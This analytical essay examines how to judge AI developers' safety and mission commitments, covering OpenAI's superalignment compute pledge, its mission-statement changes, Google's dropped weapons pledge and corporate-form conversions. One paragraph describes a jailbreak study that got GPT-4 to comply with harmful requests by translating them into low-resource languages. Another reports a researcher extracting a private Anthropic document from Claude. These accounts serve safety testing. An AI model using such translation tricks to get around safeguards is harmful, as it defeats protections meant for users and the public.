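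Anthropic's result shows how an average can hide an important change. Between the two editions, the company dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, which one reviewer said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet its overall score hardly changed, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers credited the new framework for its detailed definitions and outside reviews, so a company can evidently earn a better grade for a more thorough document even if the document commits it to less.

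The institute also has a stake in some of what it measures. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether its people endorsed a 2025 statement, backed by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, while the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not. Signing had little consequence for Z.ai, because no government has imposed such a ban.

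### Resources, and OpenAI's 20% promise

Spending on safety research is harder to fake than a policy, because chips that a company gives to safety researchers can't also train its next product. But few companies publish figures on this spending. The Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their teams without giving numbers. Z.ai said it had more than ten people, but they worked on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's limits.

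Anthropic's figure of about 6% of its AI research computing is more informative, but it covers only one week. A company that chose the week could choose one when the share was high, and it also decides which projects count as safety. Research on making a model follow instructions, for example, helps prevent accidents but also makes the product easier to sell.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team over four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people.

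Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Fortune's sources were anonymous and may have been unhappy with the company, but Leike's statement supports their main point. The team lasted less than a quarter of the promised four years, so OpenAI could have planned to deliver most of the computing later, but after it disbanded the team, that team could no longer receive it.

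OpenAI had also never made clear how it would calculate the 20%, which, according to Fortune, could have meant 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. The words "up to then" weakened the promise further, because they excluded any computing power OpenAI acquired later. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and promised the team 20 of them over four years, or five a year. If it had 1,000 units by the fourth year, it could keep the promise by giving the team 0.5% of them that year.

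A developer that wants outsiders to believe a similar promise could state it as a share of all the computing it uses each year, define which work counts, and let an auditor publish the result. An uncommitted developer would avoid doing this because it would make failure obvious.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report the models' limitations.

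Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done to meet their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and judged each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

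| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. Some may have had good reasons for publishing little, since a detailed account of their defences could help thieves.

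The scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ greatly from how they behaved. OpenAI got credit for advancing safety research during a period when it disbanded its superalignment team. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that its encryption prevents detection of child abuse on its platforms. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when other conduct contradicted it, because the promises were too vague to support a stricter standard.

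Some of the promises were also easy to keep. Every company reported what its models could do, as it would have done anyway to attract customers. Keeping a promise is better evidence of commitment when the company would have gained by breaking it.

### Costly acts and private records

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is better evidence of commitment than most acts, because many uncommitted companies would probably have accepted them. Anthropic could have saved face by agreeing to "all lawful uses" and saying that the law already protected people. The refusal is weaker evidence of impartiality, since one of the two limits Anthropic insisted on protected only Americans.

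Outsiders also need to know what a company expected to lose. A firm that gives up a product just before regulators ban it loses almost nothing, and a founder who turns down a takeover may expect a better offer next year. Documents from the time of the decision can sometimes show what the company or founder expected.

Internal documents occasionally become public through lawsuits and leaks. Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI revealed doubts about Altman that his colleagues had not shared with staff in 2023. In a leaked memo, Amodei admitted that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators. A company that wanted only to look good would hardly have published that admission. The memo shows that he recognised the moral harm and was ready to accept it.

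Outsiders can sometimes extract a developer's private document from its AI model. In 2025 an independent researcher, Richard Weiss, got Claude to output a long text in which Anthropic had described the character and values it wanted the model to have. Anthropic confirmed that the text was authentic and that the company had used it in training. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which outsiders could compare with the earlier private text.

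Private records can mislead too. Lawyers in a lawsuit choose the worst passages, and executives who expect to be sued may write with a judge in mind. Companies also differ in how easily their secrets come out, so a company with no embarrassing leaks may have nothing to hide or may be good at silencing people. According to the Future of Life Institute, of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy, and Meta has enforced an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it.

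### Testing for impartiality

Most of this evidence concerns safety, which a company can also pursue to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers. A purely selfish developer might therefore score well on every index above.

None of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index directly measures whether a company gives foreigners' interests equal weight or who receives its profits. The closest are the indicator on company structure, which covers whether enforceable rules put safety ahead of profit, and the one on military use, which covers some harm to people abroad. A better test would look at cases where an impartial developer would act differently from a merely prudent one.

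**Who receives the profits.** The OpenAI Foundation has initially committed $25 billion to curing disease and making society more resilient to AI. It promised to invest at least $1 billion of this in the year from March 2026. That minimum is less than 1% of the $130 billion that its stake in OpenAI was worth after the restructuring. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. A 5% stake would have been worth about $100 billion after Anthropic's first day of trading.

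The size of these large sums does not show impartiality. An outsider would want to know where the money goes and whether the people it helps have any connection with the company. One of OpenAI's proposals from 2026 suggests partiality toward Americans. It described a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American, but nobody else, a direct stake in the growth that AI produces. OpenAI could reply that it was advising the American government, which answers to Americans, but a company that works for all of humanity could still have proposed a share for other countries.

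Researchers can judge how a company treats people abroad by testing whether its model's safeguards work equally well for everyone. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, but anyone could repeat the test on new models each year. A company that served only its main markets would have little reason to close the gap.

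Military work is a harder test of a developer's impartiality. Reports have linked Claude to an American air strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. An impartial developer would want to know as much about harm to Iranian children as about harm to American ones. Anthropic may be unable to find out because it could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, but it accepted that restriction when it signed the contract.

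Outsiders could also judge a developer by whom it promises to warn about a dangerous model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that no written policy required it to notify any outside authority if tests found that a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind said it aims to tell "appropriate government authorities". An impartial company would promise to warn every country the danger could reach, as far as it could without helping an attacker.

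**Whether the founders give up control.** A founder who lets independent people overrule him gives outsiders some evidence of commitment, because an uncommitted founder would want to stay free to change his mind. Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the company's seven directors, but Boston 25 News explains that it chooses only three of them by itself. It nominates a fourth, and a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment and removal. The founders have therefore given up less control than if the trust chose a majority by itself.

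A founder might also keep control for impartial reasons, if he believed his successors would care less about outsiders. Control is therefore most useful as evidence when considered with the other tests. If a developer keeps all the votes and most of the profits and treats foreigners worse than citizens, outsiders have little evidence beyond its own word that it serves humanity.

### Why it is hard to credit a company's structure

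Even when outsiders agree that a company has behaved well, they may not know why. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two public benefit corporations among the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index, took the top two places. A random ranking would have only a 1 in 36 chance of producing this result, which might suggest that the legal form makes companies safer.

A similar calculation shows why that conclusion would be hasty. In the White House study, the six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety. The odds of that happening by chance are one in 8,008. The forum's guidance may have helped its members a little, but companies that already took safety seriously were also more likely to join. The members were also large companies that could afford staff to write public reports. Wang and colleagues also found that the first seven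 companies to sign the commitments averaged 69%, while the next eight averaged 45%. They suspect the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better.

Public benefit corporations raise the same problem as Danish foundations, because careful founders may be more likely to choose the form. Anthropic and OpenAI are not independent cases either, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and staff still move between the two. If both behave the same way, the reason may be their people's shared habits.

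Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. Suppose Anthropic's score fell by 0.3 in the year after its listing, while OpenAI's, which stayed private, fell by 0.1. Attributing the extra 0.2 to the listing assumes that the two scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount. But Anthropic also gave its founders new voting rights when it listed, was fighting the Pentagon in court, and had just weakened its pause pledge, while OpenAI was dealing with attacks by its own agents. Comparing only two companies can't separate the effect of the listing from the effects of these other changes.

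Researchers studying nuclear safety could compare 48 reactors that changed owners with 55 that did not. For AI developers, tracing how a company reached a particular decision is usually more useful than such a comparison. OpenAI's talks with the attorneys general, for example, are fairly good evidence that its nonprofit form affected its restructuring. To show that a company's legal form affected a decision about releasing a model, a researcher would need to know who wanted to release it, who objected and what power the objector had. Companies seldom publish any of that.

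## How commitments weaken or strengthen over time

Even strong evidence of commitment shows only how committed a developer was when it acted. A long-term goal has to survive several chief executives and many rounds of fundraising. A developer can lose it through amoral drift under market pressure, but a commitment can also weaken when no bidder or shareholder has asked for a change.

### Five routes of change

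Dependence on investors grows with each funding round. Microsoft first put $1 billion into OpenAI and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, according to Ebrahim's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. A laboratory that gets a tenth of its budget from investors can refuse a bad condition and cut its plans by a tenth. If investors supply four-fifths, refusing may force it to close. Jesse Fried told Gioino that after OpenAI's founders chose the nonprofit form, nobody chose the rest of its structure because it was the best available. The company took what it could get each time it needed money. To become less dependent on investors, a developer would have to earn enough to pay for its own research, or sign contracts whose obligations it can postpone.

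Founders also leave, and their successors inherit a goal they didn't choose. A founder can keep enough votes to dismiss a successor, but has to be willing to use them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin kept their majority of the votes when they handed the management of Alphabet to Sundar Pichai in 2019, but Google still dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025. At Anthropic, the founders' joint control lapses when too few of them remain. A board can restore a company's commitment by appointing a leader who cares more about the mission, but only if the directors still care about it.

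When dissenters leave, the people who stay choose their replacements. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that after OpenAI's crisis in 2023, most of the new directors who replaced those focused on safety came from the top of government and the technology industry. Recruiting new dissenters is slow because managers rarely look for people who will disagree with them. A company could make it easier by reserving board seats for safety specialists chosen by an outside body.

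A company can also keep the wording of its mission but change what it means. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI tied benefiting humanity to building AGI safely or helping someone else to do so. In the principles OpenAI published in April 2026, Sam Altman says the goal is to "put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as ...". On that reading, almost every new customer counts as progress towards the mission. Nobody votes on a redefinition, so outsiders can easily miss it. A company that wanted to prevent one could state in advance which results would count as failing its mission, and let someone else judge whether it had failed.

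Formal amendment is the easiest way to see a commitment change, because it has a date and usually requires a vote. A later vote can reverse the amendment, unless people have acquired new rights in the meantime. OpenAI could easily put "safely" back into its mission statement, but it couldn't restore its cap on profits without taking something valuable from people who now own ordinary shares. Amendments can also strengthen a commitment, as Veeva's conversion to a public benefit corporation did.

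### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

American nonprofits describe their mission each year on a public tax form, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still qualify for tax exemption. Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's forms for the tax years 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*.

| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Aims to "benefit humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; wants to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
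| 2018 | Drops the sentence about sharing openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | No longer wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" but to develop and deploy it itself |
| 2022 | Adds a word: AI "that safely benefits humanity" |
| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | Replaces everything with "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

"Safely" appeared on only two of OpenAI's forms, although Gioino reported that it had been in every filing before the 2024 form. Before 2022, OpenAI wrote about "safe AI technology" instead. The 2024 form was the first to leave out safety altogether.

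OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which Altman signed on 13 November 2024, still described the mission as unconstrained by any need for financial return. About six weeks earlier, OpenAI had accepted $6.6 billion that would become debt unless it restructured. OpenAI filed the next form in late 2025, around the time it completed the restructuring.

Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, reads the new wording as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. He also expects it to be hard to hold the boards of the foundation and the company accountable for safety when neither organization's mission mentions it. Fried disagrees. He told Gioino that losing the word was "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the OpenAI Foundation to focus on safety and the foundation keeps its veto.

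OpenAI's Charter gives Fried's view some support. The Charter's mission sentence, written in 2018, is nearly identical to the one on the 2024 form, so OpenAI replaced one official version of its mission with another that was already years old. In the Charter's next sentence, OpenAI says it will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", but it did not copy that sentence onto the form.

Fried is also more convincing about enforcement, at least for now. A court can more easily enforce the specific duties in the 2025 agreements than one adverb in a mission statement. But if the attorneys general relaxed those agreements, as Fried suspects OpenAI may ask them to, the mission statement would matter more, and it would no longer help anyone arguing for safety.

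The phrase about financial return may be the greater loss. It had been on every form since 2016, but by late 2024 it was hard to believe, so deleting it made the form more accurate. The nonprofit had limited means of enforcing either phrase. It reported two employees and three voting directors for 2023, when the company it governed had about 770 staff.

The 2026 principles also omit the Charter's promise to assist a careful rival that is close to AGI, as Desmarais (2026) notes in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. She concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside, which goes a little too far because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the promise in it. In the new principles, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". It doesn't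 say what would start such a period, whereas the Charter gave a typical trigger for its promise.

### Google, from "Don't be evil" to the weapons pledge

Google's founders put "Don't be evil" in their 2004 prospectus and argued that doing good would serve shareholders best in the long run. Boston 25 News notes that the motto was never legally binding. In 2018 Google removed most mentions of it from the staff code of conduct but kept it in the closing line. Fortune's *Google’s AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025) calls the motto "dead and buried", which is therefore a slight exaggeration.

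That same year Google made a much more specific promise. It had been helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned in May, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google published its principles on 7 June and did not renew the contract.

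In Google's *AI Principles*, the company listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

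Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, according to Fortune (2025). In *Responsible AI*, the post that introduced the new principles, Google argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, that bodies such as the G7 had since published their own standards, and that democracies should lead in a global competition. The post did not mention the dropped pledges, an omission three US senators complained about in a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2025).

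In 2018, Google ruled out weapons however large the benefits, and weighed benefits against risks only for technologies likely to cause overall harm. In 2025 it extended this weighing, the most flexible rule on the 2018 list, to all its work. It now promises to assess whether the benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, calls the change a broken promise.

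Staff pressure had produced the pledge, but that pressure had weakened by 2025. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with Israel's government, saying the employees had disrupted its offices. It later signed the Pentagon contract that a DeepMind researcher resigned over.

### Telling drift from learning

A company may also change a commitment because it has learned something. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it feared misuse. Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry" and says it taught OpenAI to release systems in stages and learn from how people use them.

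When a company changes a commitment, it helps to ask whether it said in advance what would justify the change, whether it has explained why its original reason for the commitment no longer applies, and whether another safeguard against the same harm followed. It also helps to look at many changes together to see whether any of them cost the company money.

| | OpenAI publishes less of its research | OpenAI removes its profit cap | Google drops its weapons pledge |
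|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen? | Yes, in the 2018 Charter | No | Only vaguely: "this list may evolve" |
| Original reason answered? | Yes, by citing safety and security | In part | No |
| Substitute safeguard? | A promise to share more safety research | A safety veto, and a duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions | A weighing of benefits against risks |
| Good for revenue? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

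OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that without a profit cap, the company might try "to capture value without bound" and deploy something catastrophically dangerous. In May 2025 Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Competition limits how much any one company can earn, but it also gives each company a reason to hurry, which is the danger the cap was supposed to reduce.

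Google's removal of its 2018 weapons pledge looks mostly like drift. Its argument about general-purpose technology sounds like learning, because a company that sells one model to millions of customers can't easily control every use. But the pledge covered only technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, so Google could have sold a general-purpose model to almost anyone and still refused to build a targeting system. Google (2026) says it updated the principles to reflect its "latest understanding" of AI's opportunities and risks, but doesn't say what it had come to understand about weapons.

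All three changes in the table were good for revenue. If learning were equally likely to raise or lower a company's revenue, three changes in a row would all favour revenue one time in eight, and ten in a row about one time in a thousand. This is only a rough guide, because developers who start out too cautious will mostly loosen their restrictions as they learn, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and critics tend to collect the changes that look bad. Anthropic's dropped pause pledge is a mixed case by these tests, since the company gave detailed reasons and added risk reports, but the timing was convenient for it.

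### Hospitals, insurers and Etsy

AI developers are too new to show how changing from nonprofit to for-profit form turns out, but many American hospitals and health insurers have made that change. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) compared 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar ones that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 points at the others. The researchers found no significant difference in death rates, quality of care or the share of poor patients treated.

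Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan (2002) had found worse effects in older Medicare records. In the first year or two after a hospital's conversion, more patients died, while profits rose and staffing fell. The harm then largely faded. The two results may differ because, by the later period, the government had begun to publish measures of each hospital's quality, which made it harder for hospitals to lower quality unnoticed.

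Leemore Dafny (2019) studied Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers that became for-profit companies in 11 states. Where a converted insurer had a large market share, both it and its rivals raised their premiums. Dafny did not find the same effect where the insurer's share was small. Together, the studies suggest that conversion does the most harm where customers have few alternatives or can't see what they are getting. Both could be true for customers of powerful AI models. However, the studies measured effects on patients and policyholders, and the people at greatest risk from an AI model may not be its customers.

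Regulators have also required nonprofits that convert to for-profit companies to compensate the public. When the insurer Health Net converted in 1992, California required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a health foundation. Ebrahim compares this favourably with the 26% that the OpenAI Foundation received, which is a little unfair to OpenAI because it already had outside investors with claims on its profits. In 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner went further and blocked the conversion and sale of CareFirst, a Blue Cross insurer. The state then strengthened CareFirst's commitment to its nonprofit mission by writing it into law.

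Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, shows how several causes of change can combine. It held a certificate of social responsibility from the nonprofit B Lab when it went public in April 2015. By early 2017 its shares were well below their offer price and activist investors were demanding changes. In May the board replaced the chief executive, and within months Etsy had cut more than a fifth of its staff. In November it gave up the certificate because, to keep it, B Lab would have required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation.

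The listing was only one of the causes. Etsy had loosened its definition of "handmade" in 2013, while it was still private, to let sellers use outside manufacturers. It also still pursued some social aims after listing, and in 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from its deliveries. But the listing gave investors a way to press for a new leader, and that leader made the largest changes.

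### How long a commitment lasts

Small yearly risks add up. If a developer has a 5% chance of losing a commitment each year, the chance that it lasts n years is

0.95ⁿ

If a commitment has a 5% risk of ending each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, 36% of lasting twenty and 8% of lasting fifty. Fifty years is a modest span for a long-term goal, but the yearly risk would have to be below 1.4% for the commitment to have an even chance of lasting that long.

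Real risks cluster around events such as stock-market listings, large funding rounds and changes of leader. Suppose that a developer faces a 1% risk in each of eight quiet years and a 20% risk in each of two years with such an event. The chance that its commitment lasts the decade is

0.99⁸ × 0.8² ≈ 59%

which is almost the same as with a steady 5%. The difference is in what the developer can do about it. Halving the risk in the two eventful years raises the chance to 75%, whereas halving it in all eight quiet years raises it only to 61%. A founder who has time to negotiate just a few protections should therefore concentrate on the terms of a listing and on who will choose the next chief executive.

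The calculation also assumes that a lost commitment never returns. If a developer has a 5% chance each year of losing a commitment it holds and a 2% chance of regaining one it has lost, then in the long run it will hold the commitment about 29% of the time (2 ÷ (2 + 5)).

### The cost of locking a mission in

Rules that protect a mission from pressure also block corrections to it, so making missions as hard to alter as the law allows would make sense only if most changes were drift. In 2016, for example, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. If its founders had made that permanently binding, OpenAI would now have to publish models that it considered too dangerous to release.

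Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth around $10 million to help people in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. When Shell bought the oil company a few years later, the bequest grew to more than $250 million. The foundation managing it asked a court for permission to spend some of the money in poorer neighbouring counties, and in 1986 the court refused. The restriction worked as intended, but it preserved a preference for a small and mostly prosperous group.

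Whether to lock in a mission depends on how likely and how harmful drift would be compared with being stuck with a serious mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lock reduces the chance of drift over twenty years from 64% to 20% but raises the chance of being stuck with such a mistake from 5% to 30%. Drift becomes 44 percentage points less likely and uncorrected error 25 points more likely, so the lock is worth having unless the error would do more than about 1.8 times as much harm as drift. Founders can't be confident of either estimate in a field that changes as fast as AI.

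Some long-lived organisations have protected their purpose while changing their legal form. Ernst Abbe set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889 to own the German optics company. In 2004 the foundation turned its businesses into separate stock companies but remained their sole owner. The Scott Trust, created in 1936 to protect the independence of the Guardian newspaper, became a limited company in 2008 because the original trust could not last for ever. These examples show that this approach can work, but because both organisations survived, we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

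*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises conflicting findings on who should guard the purpose of a company owned by a foundation. Separating the foundation's directors from the company's managers helps stop the profit motive from taking over. But these companies also do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners, which takes time and close involvement. According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to come to see themselves as owners, given their one-year terms and the early departures.

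A company could also make its commitments easy to strengthen and hard to weaken. Someone would then have to decide whether each proposed change strengthens or weakens them. A company will usually describe its own proposal as an improvement, as Google did in 2025, so an outside body with the power to disagree could make that decision more credibly.
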